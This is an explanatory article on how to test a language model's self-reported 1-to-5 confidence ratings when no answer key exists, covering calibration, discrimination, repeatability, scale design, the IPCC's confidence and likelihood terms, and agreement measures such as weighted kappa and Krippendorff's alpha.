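# Testing a model's five-point confidence ratings when there is no answer key

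## What a five-point confidence rating claims, and why it can be hard to check

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Users often ask a model to rate its confidence in its own answer, or in a claim they give it, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Someone with a thousand machine-written claims and time to check only fifty could use these ratings to choose which fifty, but the ratings are a useful guide only if claims with higher ratings are correct more often. The usual way to test this is to compare the answers with the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, but often nobody has them.

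A historian might ask a model what primarily caused the Bronze Age collapse, the breakdown of several eastern Mediterranean states around 1200 BC. If the model answers drought, with "confidence 4 out of 5", it isn't obvious what would make that 4 wrong.

Suppose a model answers that drought caused some event and rates its confidence 4 out of 5. If a 4 means something like "right four times in five", proof that drought was not the cause wouldn't show that the rating was wrong, because one in five answers rated 4 should be wrong. Proof that drought was the cause wouldn't show that the rating was right either, since a 3 or a 5 would also have fitted that fact. A single rating short of certainty can hardly be wrong by itself. The way a model uses 4s in general can be wrong, but that shows only over many answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and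 von der Wense (2026) make the same point about confidence scores in general. They write that the match between confidence and correctness is a property of a population of answers, and that a model can have this property even if nobody knows in advance which individual answers are right.

So take an invented example, to which the later tests return. A model rates 1,000 claims. It gives 50 of them a 1, 100 a 2, 200 a 3, 400 a 4 and 250 a 5. The average rating is 3.7, and 65% of the claims get a 4 or a 5. Anyone can work that out without an answer key, and it leaves the main question untouched. Here are two imaginary keys, both consistent with those counts:

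| Rating | Claims | Correct under key A | Correct under key B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 36 (72%) |
| 2 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 72 (72%) |
| 3 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 144 (72%) |
| 4 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 288 (72%) |
| 5 | 250 | 230 (92%) | 180 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |

Under key A, a person who checks the 150 claims rated 1 or 2 finds 100 of the 280 errors. Under key B, the same check finds 42, which is what 150 claims picked at random would yield on average. The ratings and the model's overall accuracy are the same in both cases. Weather forecasters call the tendency to predict extreme values "sharpness". A model that uses the whole scale shows only sharpness, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts, warns that a sharp forecast can still be wrong.

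### Why the answer may be missing

Some ratings can be checked later because the claim is about the future. If a model rates the claim that a river will flood a town before the end of March, a scorer can check the rating in April. *SocietyBench* (2026) tests forecasts of this kind by showing the model everything up to a cutoff date and asking for the probability that an event falls within a dated window. The scorer compares that probability with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The events are past ones, disguised by replacing the names and shifting the dates. This lets the scorer check the forecasts without waiting, provided the model does not recognise the events.

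The tense of a question is a poor guide to whether its answer is available. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) includes 48 questions about the future that anyone can settle now by calculation, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. It also includes 54 questions about the present that depend on something hidden, such as whether a fair die that someone has just rolled and covered shows at least 6. The right confidence in the die example is still known to be one in six, but for real questions it is almost never known.

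In other cases, nobody doubts that an answer exists, but establishing it would take too much work. A reader might need months to find out whether any of 40,000 emails in a lawsuit mentions a side agreement. Unsolved research problems are harder still, because reading alone won't settle them. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started from about 3 million and used language models to screen for, among other things, an objective and verifiable answer. Because they had no answer key, they built automated checks mainly to rule out false answers, which is much easier than proving an answer true. The best model's answers passed the checks on 15% of the questions, and human experts then had to judge whether those answers were correct. To learn how well the checks worked, Nie and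 colleagues had to run them on a separate set of hard questions with known answers. Most tests of confidence ratings also rely on questions with known answers, and their results apply to questions without a key only to the extent that the two sets are similar.

The historian's question is harder still, because informed people disagree about it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses it as an example of a disputed topic, along with whether seed oils cause inflammation. These seem to be different sorts of dispute. Better trials could in principle settle the one about seed oils. But even if two historians had all the facts about the Bronze Age, they might still disagree about what makes one cause the "primary" one. In that case, there may be no single correct answer for the model to be confident about.

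One option is to set a norm for how a model should behave. The instructions in *Reliable Behavior Discovery* assume that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. Somebody chose that figure, and it can't be derived from facts about seed oils or the Bronze Age. Another option is to use the spread of human opinion as the standard, which is workable but tests something other than truth. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) shows that people and models can differ widely on religious questions, where there is no answer key to show which side is right. When asked for their own confidence on a scale that runs past 6, the models averaged between 5.48 and 6.07 for scientific beliefs and between 2.10 and 3.38 for religious ones. The human participants started at 5.93 and 5.39, respectively.

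A question can also end up in the wrong group. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from a standard trivia collection, which supplies an answer for each, and had to drop one about the origin of French fries because people dispute the answer. A batch of 1,000 real claims will probably mix forecasts, facts that take a lot of time or money to check, and live controversies, so it helps to label the claims before choosing a test.

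### Four things a rating can get right or wrong

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Measuring it requires someone to decide what share each point on the scale stands for. If a 4 stands for 80% and a 2 for 40%, the 4s and 2s in the invented example are perfectly calibrated under key A.

**Discrimination** is a model's tendency to rate its correct answers higher than its wrong ones, however high or low its ratings are overall. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its discrimination unchanged.

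**Reliability** is the degree to which ratings of the same item agree across repeated ratings, rewordings, and raters.

Each of these can hold while another fails, as three ways of rating 100 answers show:

| What the model does | Calibration | Discrimination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer a 4 on every run; 80 are correct | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Gives the 80 correct answers a 4 and the 20 wrong ones a 2 on every run | Fails | Holds | Holds |
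| Gives 50 answers a 4 (40 correct) and 50 a 2 (20 correct) on each run, but half the answers swap ratings between runs | Holds | Holds in part | Fails |

The ratings in the middle row are off, even though the model seems to be doing very well. Its 4s are always right when they should be right 80% of the time, and its 2s are never right when they should be right 40% of the time. In the bottom row, 25 of the original 4s keep their rating, all of them correct, and 25 former 2s become 4s, 15 of them correct. The 4s are therefore right 40 times out of 50 again, so a scorer who looked at either run alone would find no problem.

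Poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, treat calibration and resolution (a close relative of discrimination) as independent, and note that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can never improve resolution. Similarly, if a model's 4s are right 60% of the time, users can read a 4 as 60%, but relabelling the ratings won't identify the 20 wrong answers in the top row of the table. Repairing calibration also requires marked answers, which are scarce here.

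Zhu and Ebert call calibration "reliability", as is standard among forecasters. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* likewise plot how closely forecast probabilities correspond to the actual chance of an event. In psychology, reliability means repeatability, so a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily confuse evidence of repeatability with evidence of calibration.

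**Validity** is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the rating as a measure of what it is said to measure. It depends on how the rating is used. A model's ratings might sort trivia answers well but, on ancient history, track only how often a topic comes up in the model's training text. Users who took those ratings for the chance of being correct would be misreading them. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), which concerns models that grade students' answers, warns that high performance on one dataset establishes neither reliability nor validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) restates an old rule of psychological measurement, "No measure can be more valid than it is reliable", because random variation in a score weakens every correlation that could have counted as evidence of validity. A reliable rating can still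 be invalid, as the top row of the table shows, since a model that always writes 4 is perfectly repeatable but gives no information about which answers to trust.

### The rating is generated text

The model in the historian's case produced the "4" after "drought" by the same process as the rest of its reply. Two other quantities are also called a model's confidence, and people sometimes assume that the stated number measures one of them.

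The first is token probability. A token is a short piece of text, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An engineer with access to these figures can see how probable "drought" was. This mainly measures the wording, since "drought" and "a long dry spell" would split the probability between them although they give the same answer. The second quantity is how often the model repeats an answer, which anyone can measure by asking the question twenty times and counting how often the answer is drought.

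A model's stated confidence can be far from its token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average token-probability confidence on the same items. The token probability also changes with the prompt, so it isn't a fixed standard for checking the stated number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four question sets. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

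It is less clear what the stated number is based on. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers also work. Six measures based on token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while its internal state just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted that state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer while generating it and retrieves the result when prompted for it.

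Miao and Ungar (2026) report less encouraging results in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found one internal direction that predicted whether the model would be correct and another that predicted how much confidence it would state. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). When the model had to solve a problem and rate itself in one go, the corresponding directions partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

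These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues had the model rate an answer it could already see, whereas the near-zero figure compares ratings the model gave without answering with a separate run in which it only answered. A rating can also rest on a real self-evaluation that is only a mediocre guide to whether the answer is correct. Both teams used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither result settles how those models behave. Habits of phrasing probably affect ratings too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro put most of their ratings on three of the 101 possible numbers.

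Repeating the question is no better as a substitute. Meyer and colleagues asked two commercial models each trivia question three more times. One model repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and the other repeated two of its eight. The samples are tiny, but they show that a model can be consistently wrong. The link between a model's wording and its consistency also varies with the subject. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated how consistent each of 13 models was across repeated answers when it used a given hedging phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's consistency score from one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

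The historian sees only the text. Most commercial systems do not expose their token probabilities, and few users will ask the same question twenty times. Evidence that another signal is well calibrated therefore doesn't show that the model's written rating of 4 is, and the rating needs separate tests.

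## Deciding what each point on the scale means

Under key A in the invented example, 80% of the 4s are right, which is perfect calibration only if a 4 means an 80% chance of being right. If it means 70%, the model is a little too cautious, and if it means 95%, the model is badly overconfident. If a 4 only means "more confident than a 3", the 80% has to be compared with the accuracy of the 3s. If it means "good sources support this claim", counting correct claims is the wrong test. Someone who hasn't chosen between these meanings can always find one that lets the model pass.

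If the instruction is only "rate your confidence from 1 to 5", the model has to interpret the scale itself, and its interpretation may change from one question to the next. Whoever writes the instruction should therefore choose a meaning for each point and state it.

### Four readings of one number

Four sensible readings of "confidence" can lead to four different ratings of the same claim. In the invented example below, a merchant ship left port in the winter of 1840 and nobody saw it again. A model claims that it sank in a storm.

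A rating can mean the probability that a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a storm sank a ship that was lost in winter. Shipping records show that storms sank about 70% of the ships lost on its route in that season, and nobody knows of anything that sets this ship apart. If a 4 covers probabilities between 60% and 80%, the claim gets a 4.

The rating could instead describe the strength of the evidence. Nobody has found a wreck, a survivor's letter or a weather log, so all the evidence concerns other ships, and the rating would be perhaps a 2. Strong evidence often goes with high probability, but not always. The evidence about a fair die is very strong, yet the chance of rolling a six is only one in six.

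A rating could also describe how much experts would agree with a claim. Eleven of the twelve historians who have written about the ship accept the storm explanation, so it would get a 5. They may all have relied on the same early account, which would weaken the evidence that they are right but would not change the rating.

Lastly, the rating could give the likelihood that the claim will survive further inquiry. A survey team plans to search the seabed next summer. It might find signs of a fire, or that the cargo had shifted before the storm, in which case historians would probably reword the claim. If there is an even chance that historians will still accept the claim as it stands in five years, it gets a 3. If the team cancels its search, the rating should rise to a 5 because nobody is likely to overturn the claim, even though it is no more likely to be true. A survival rating therefore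 needs a date and a description of the expected inquiry.

| Reading | Question | Rating | What to compare the ratings with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it that a storm sank the ship? | 4 | The truth, over many claims |
| Evidence | How good is the evidence about this ship? | 2 | An independent assessment of the sources |
| Expert agreement | How widely would historians accept the claim? | 5 | A poll of historians |
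| Survival | How likely are historians to accept the claim in five years? | 3 | What historians accept in five years |

All four ratings can be right at once. The agreement reading is the easiest to test without an answer key, because a pollster could survey the historians. But a model could predict their views perfectly and share all their mistakes. A user who mistook the rating for a probability would trust the claim too much if given that model's 5, and too little if given the 2.

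### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried more than one of these readings. Its reports rate confidence in their main findings as very low, low, medium, high or very high.

At first, the IPCC defined these levels with numbers. Its instructions to authors (IPCC, 2005) defined very high confidence as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high as about 8 in 10, medium as about 5 in 10, low as about 2 in 10, and very low as less than 1 in 10. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* shows that the definitions also appeared in published reports. Under this probability reading, a scorer with enough settled findings could check the ratings by counting how many findings at each level were correct.

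Five years later the IPCC dropped the numbers from its confidence scale but kept the words. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the two sets of instructions, links the change to an outside review, which had recommended against using the scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011), in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*, also report that two of the IPCC's three working groups had sometimes interpreted and used the numerical scales inconsistently, and that the third had not used them at all.

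The replacement comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. It combines the evidence and agreement readings, in three steps:

1. The authors judge the evidence by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and call it limited, medium or robust. They also judge agreement, and call it low, medium or high. This gives nine possible combinations.
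2. They decide whether they know enough to state a level of confidence. With limited evidence and low agreement, they report those two terms and stop.
3. If they can put a probability on the finding, they may state that as well or instead. They can use one of seven likelihood terms, which run from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%).

Agreement here means consensus across the scientific community, which differs from consistency because several poor studies can all reach the same result without persuading anyone. No formula converts the nine combinations of evidence and agreement into the five confidence levels. Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but authors may give different levels to findings with the same combination. For the lost ship, they would probably report limited evidence and high agreement. The guidance allows them to assign a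 confidence level in such a case but doesn't specify which.

Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. A finding can therefore have high confidence and a low likelihood, as when scientists understand an event well enough to be sure that it is rare. The guidance states that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

The IPCC kept this division by using the same note for its next full assessment, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the history of these scales. But the division hasn't been easy to apply. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood studied three later IPCC reports and interviewed IPCC authors, who pointed to persistent sources of confusion in the framework. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* similarly criticises the framework for often leading to statements based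 on expert judgement "rather than a transparent and replicable process". A one-line prompt is unlikely to avoid problems that specialists run into even with written guidance and years to work on a report.

Someone could borrow the IPCC's confidence levels for a model's ratings, with 1 for very low and 5 for very high. But nobody could then measure calibration, because a 4 would not imply any particular share of correct answers. A scorer could check only weaker things, such as whether the 4s are right more often than the 3s, or whether two assessors with the same sources choose the same level. For most users, it seems better to keep evidence and agreement separate from probability, as the IPCC does, by asking the model to describe the first two in words and use the number only for probability.

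### Whether five points are too few

Even a well-defined scale may be too coarse to express differences in a model's confidence. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the range of numbers models could use to rate their confidence. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen3. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (a sample of MMLU), 1,319 maths word problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). All the questions have known answers.

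After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number. The prompt explained only the two ends of the scale, as "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". Five of the scales started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Three more ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60, and another five had unusual limits, such as 7 to 79. A seventh, smaller model, Llama 3 8B, used only the five scales that started at 0.

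On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, or "absolute certainty", for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

The habit persisted when the scale changed. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of the ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings bunched near the top and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. So stating a scale in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, and the same may be true of written definitions.

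Dai and Wang compared the scales mainly by metacognitive sensitivity, or meta-d′, a measure of discrimination. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted a rating as "high confidence" if it was above a fixed cut-off, using two cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95. They then found the share of correct answers with high confidence and the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and converted each share to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. The sensitivity is the first z-score minus the second. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, the z-scores are about 1 and 0, so the sensitivity is about 1. If high confidence is equally common among correct and wrong answers, the sensitivity is 0.

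The table gives the sensitivity for two of the models and the average for all seven. It also shows how many values on each scale lie above each cut-off.

| Scale | Values above 0.9 | Values above 0.95 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 2 | 1 | 1.92 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 5 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
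| 0–100 | 10 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.51 |

Every model had its lowest sensitivity on the 0–5 scale and its highest on the 0–20 scale. The main models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the differences in sensitivity come from the ratings, not the answers.

The cut-offs make it harder to tell how much this result counts against a scale from 1 to 5. On the 0–5 scale, a 4 becomes 0.8 after rescaling, which is below both cut-offs, so only a 5 counts as high confidence and the measure treats a 4 exactly like a 0. On a 1–5 scale, a 4 would become 0.75. The model described earlier, which gives all its correct answers a 4 and all its wrong ones a 2, would therefore get no credit for separating right from wrong perfectly, because none of its ratings is above the cut-off.

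On both the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value is above either cut-off, yet every model did better on the 0–10 scale. Having only one value above the cut-off therefore can't explain the whole result. But the top value may cover different answers on each scale. A model that would rate an answer 9 out of 10 has to choose between 4 and 5 on the shorter scale. If it often chooses 5, more of its wrong answers will count as high confidence. A coarse scale and a high cut-off could therefore make results worse together in a way that neither would alone. It is hard to say how much worse, partly because the results by scale are reported without saying which of the two cut-offs was used.

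Dai and Wang also calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it was also worst on the 0–5 scale for all six main models. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.09 on 0–5 and 0.05 on 0–20. However, ECE assumes that a 4 out of 5 means 80% and a 3 means 60%, and nobody had told the models this. AUROC would be a better check because it uses every point on the scale and doesn't require treating ratings as probabilities. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

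A 0–5 scale probably loses some information. We don't know how much a 1–5 scale would lose if the prompt defined every point, because the experiment included neither that scale nor definitions of the middle points. Anyone free to choose the scale could ask the model for a number from 0 to 20, as Dai and Wang recommend, store it, and group the results into five levels for readers. The grouped ratings would still need their own tests.

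### Why a study of grading seems to favour 0–5

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It found that people and models agreed most when grading on a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models each scored the same 150 items on three scales, with 25 items drawn from each of six collections. The tasks included judging how similar two sentences were, how toxic a text was, how good a summary was, and whether an answer was true.

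The researchers then compared the average human score with the average model score, using an agreement statistic whose maximum is 1. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 was small and didn't hold for every task: 0–100 did best for sentence similarity, and 0–10 did best for answers in conversation. Li and colleagues also let graders use fractions such as 3.7. Because this gave their 0–5 scale many more than six values, the study can't show that a few whole numbers are enough.

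The more important difference is in what the two studies measured. Agreement on grades is high when people and models give the same number to the same text. Dai and Wang wanted to measure a model's knowledge of its own errors, which is high when the model gives its correct answers higher numbers than its wrong ones. Suppose five answers are true but clumsy and five are false but well written. If the people and the model all give the true ones a 3 and the false ones a 4, they agree perfectly, but every false answer gets a higher grade than every true one. A model could also give its correct answers a 2 and its wrong ones a 1. Perhaps no human grader would choose those numbers, but they would distinguish every wrong answer from the correct ones.

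Li and colleagues' results are therefore useful to someone who wants a model to mark essays as a teacher would. They don't offset the 0–5 scale's poor results in the other study, because a scale that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other.

### A written definition for each point

The definitions below use the probability reading. It suits someone who has a thousand claims and time to check only fifty, and it is the reading that allows a direct test of calibration.

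| Rating | Definition to put in the prompt | Provisional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very probably wrong. Of ten answers like this, about one would be correct. | 0.1 |
| 2 | More likely wrong than right. About three in ten would be correct. | 0.3 |
| 3 | About as likely right as wrong. About five in ten would be correct. | 0.5 |
| 4 | More likely right than wrong, with a real chance of error. About seven in ten would be correct. | 0.7 |
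| 5 | Very probably right. About nine in ten would be correct. | 0.9 |

The prompt should also say what counts as correct and let the model decline to give a number. Without that option, the model will tend to give a 3 both to answers with a real 50% chance of being correct and to answers it has no basis for judging. Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed the same problem when they told IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and the IPCC had already warned in 2005 against overusing a middle category as a "safe" option. Declining is also appropriate when a question is contested and has no single correct answer.

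Some points on the scale don't make sense for some questions. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question and rates its answer 1 has given "no" a 90% chance, so it should have answered "no". With four options, the most likely one must have at least a 25% chance, which rules out a 1. Low ratings make more sense for open questions, where even the best guess may be unlikely to be right, and for claims that the user supplies.

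The probabilities are a convention, set at the midpoints of five equal bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and no evidence shows that models use the ratings this way. Equal bands are simple but may not be the most useful choice. The top band treats an answer with an 81% chance of being right the same as one with a 99% chance, and that difference might matter a lot to a doctor or an engineer. If a model's 5s were right 99% of the time, it would look underconfident by nine percentage points because the scale stops at 90%.

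Other probabilities were possible for each level. The IPCC's old numbers put the second and fourth levels at about 0.2 and 0.8. Dai and Wang's rescaling, applied to a 1–5 scale, would give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The choice affects whether the same answers count as overconfident or underconfident. Under key A from the invented example, the 4s are right 80% of the time and the 5s 92% of the time. By the provisional probabilities, the 4s are underconfident by ten points and the 5s by two. By the IPCC's old numbers, both are well calibrated. By the rescaled numbers, the 4s are underconfident by five points and the 5s overconfident by eight.

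The percentage for each level must be set before anyone marks the answers, because a scorer who picks the percentages afterwards can make almost any set of ratings look calibrated. Every level needs one, since a single level can match by luck. Under key B, where the ratings are unrelated to which claims are correct, the 4s are right 72% of the time, only two points from their provisional value. Under key A, where the ratings are useful, the 4s miss by ten points. Checking the other levels shows that the ratings are poor under key B, where the 1s are also right 72% of the time but should be right 10% of the time.

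## Testing whether ratings repeat and whether raters agree

Without an answer key, a tester can still ask a model for its ratings again and see whether they match. This check is more basic than testing whether about seven in ten of the model's 4s are correct, which requires marked answers. If a model rates a claim 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, though nothing about the claim has changed, a user has little reason to act on either rating.

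### What to change and what to keep the same

Suppose the historian asks about the Bronze Age collapse twice and gets "drought, 4" the first time and "invasion, 2" the second. Both ratings might be sensible, because the answer changed too. As Kim and Kang point out, studies that change the prompt usually change the scored answer as well. A tester can avoid this problem by saving each answer and having the model rate the saved text every time. Each rating should come from a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier number.

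With a sample of, say, 100 saved answers, a tester can make five comparisons:

| Comparison | What changes | What a different rating points to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | Nothing | Chance variation in the model's output |
| Reworded question | The phrasing of the question, not its meaning | Sensitivity to how the user asks |
| Changed prompt | The rating instructions, such as the order of the definitions | Sensitivity to how the tester asks |
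| Second model | The model | Different knowledge, or a different use of the scale |
| Human raters | The kind of rater | Different knowledge, or unclear definitions |

The plain repeat comes first because it sets the baseline. If 20 of the 100 ratings change when nothing else does, and 22 change after a rewording, the rewording has probably made little difference. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three sources of variation on a plain repeat: the random choice of tokens, small rounding differences in computation, and unannounced updates to the model. Testers often set to 0 the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of tokens is, but this deals only with the first source, so the repeat is still necessary. Three runs are probably enough. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten in *Rating Roulette* and found that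 the number of runs had no significant effect on their measure of repeatability.

A reworded question has to keep the original meaning. "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?" is a fair substitute for "What primarily caused the Bronze Age collapse?", but "Why did the Bronze Age collapse happen?" can be answered with a longer list of causes, so a different rating would be reasonable.

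At least two human raters should work from the same definitions as the model, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement the definitions make possible. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared agreement between models and humans with agreement among humans on yes-or-no judgements about political texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and gave the same written rules to 13 models, 165 online workers and three doctoral students (themselves). The students didn't discuss hard cases, since that would have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

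When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the rules may allow both readings. Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules and found that agreement rose both among humans and between humans and models, which suggests that unclear rules had caused some of the disagreement. So if two people can't agree on which claims deserve a 4, the tester should rewrite the definition of a 4 before concluding that the model is wrong.

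### How stable the ratings are

Researchers have often skipped these comparisons. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), in most benchmarks of stated confidence, researchers use a single prompt and so assume that wording doesn't matter. But that paper and Kim and Kang both cite earlier studies in which stated confidence changed with the prompt.

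Simple rewordings that keep the meaning can have little effect, though. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction to answer it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, among answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on one question set and 0.98 on another, so it typically moved by only one or two percentage points.

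Rewording the request for confidence seems to matter somewhat more. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of a request for a number between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Chance variation alone could keep the correlations that far below 1, which is another reason to run the plain repeat. A correlation also doesn't reflect a change in level, so it would have been the same if the second wording had raised every score by 0.1.

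High stability isn't always good, because a model may give nearly the same rating whichever answer it is rating. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the models' confidence in them. The confidence gap between answers that meant different things was only 0.03 to 0.07 larger than the gap between answers that meant the same thing. The usual tests can easily miss this problem. In a simulation, a confidence score that reflected only how hard each question was, and ignored the answer, still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score could help someone decide which questions to check, but it couldn't help the historian choose between drought and invasion. A repeat test should therefore include some answers with a deliberately altered meaning, to see whether the ratings change.

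Ratings of other things can be much less stable. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge other models' writing, three times each with the same prompt. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they picked the better of two conversations. On the conversation task, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. The models were judging quality rather than rating confidence, and they are well behind the current best, so these results suggest that confidence ratings could also be unstable but don't provide an estimate of how unstable.

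Averages can repeat well even when single ratings don't. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 50 models. Three of the items appeared twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same response both times in 70.5% of cases, and the correlation between the first and second responses was 0.55. But when the same 35 items appeared in different questionnaires, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.915. The average rating of 3.7 in the invented example might likewise stay the same every week while the ratings of individual claims change. Those ratings would then be of little use for choosing which fifty claims to check.

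Averaging several ratings seems to work better than setting the temperature to 0 to make the ratings repeat. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), GPT-4o graded responses from 1 to 5. The average of five grades sampled with random variation correlated at 0.666 with human grades, compared with 0.635 for a single grade without random variation. An average can also be 4.5 when the model's ratings are split between 4 and 5.

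### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same number. On a five-point scale, the share of ratings within one point of each other is also worth reporting. Percent agreement doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a task with two labels, where raters use one label 95% of the time. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

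Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each point on the scale. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense for ordered ratings. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty and equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is the distance squared, so a 1 against a 5 gets a penalty 16 times as large as a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa suits two raters, or two runs of one model, when both have rated every item.

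Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient for three or more runs, or when the model sometimes doesn't give a number, because it takes any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It too equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The version for ordered categories bases the distance between two points on how many of the ratings lie between them, so it doesn't assume that the five points are equally far apart.

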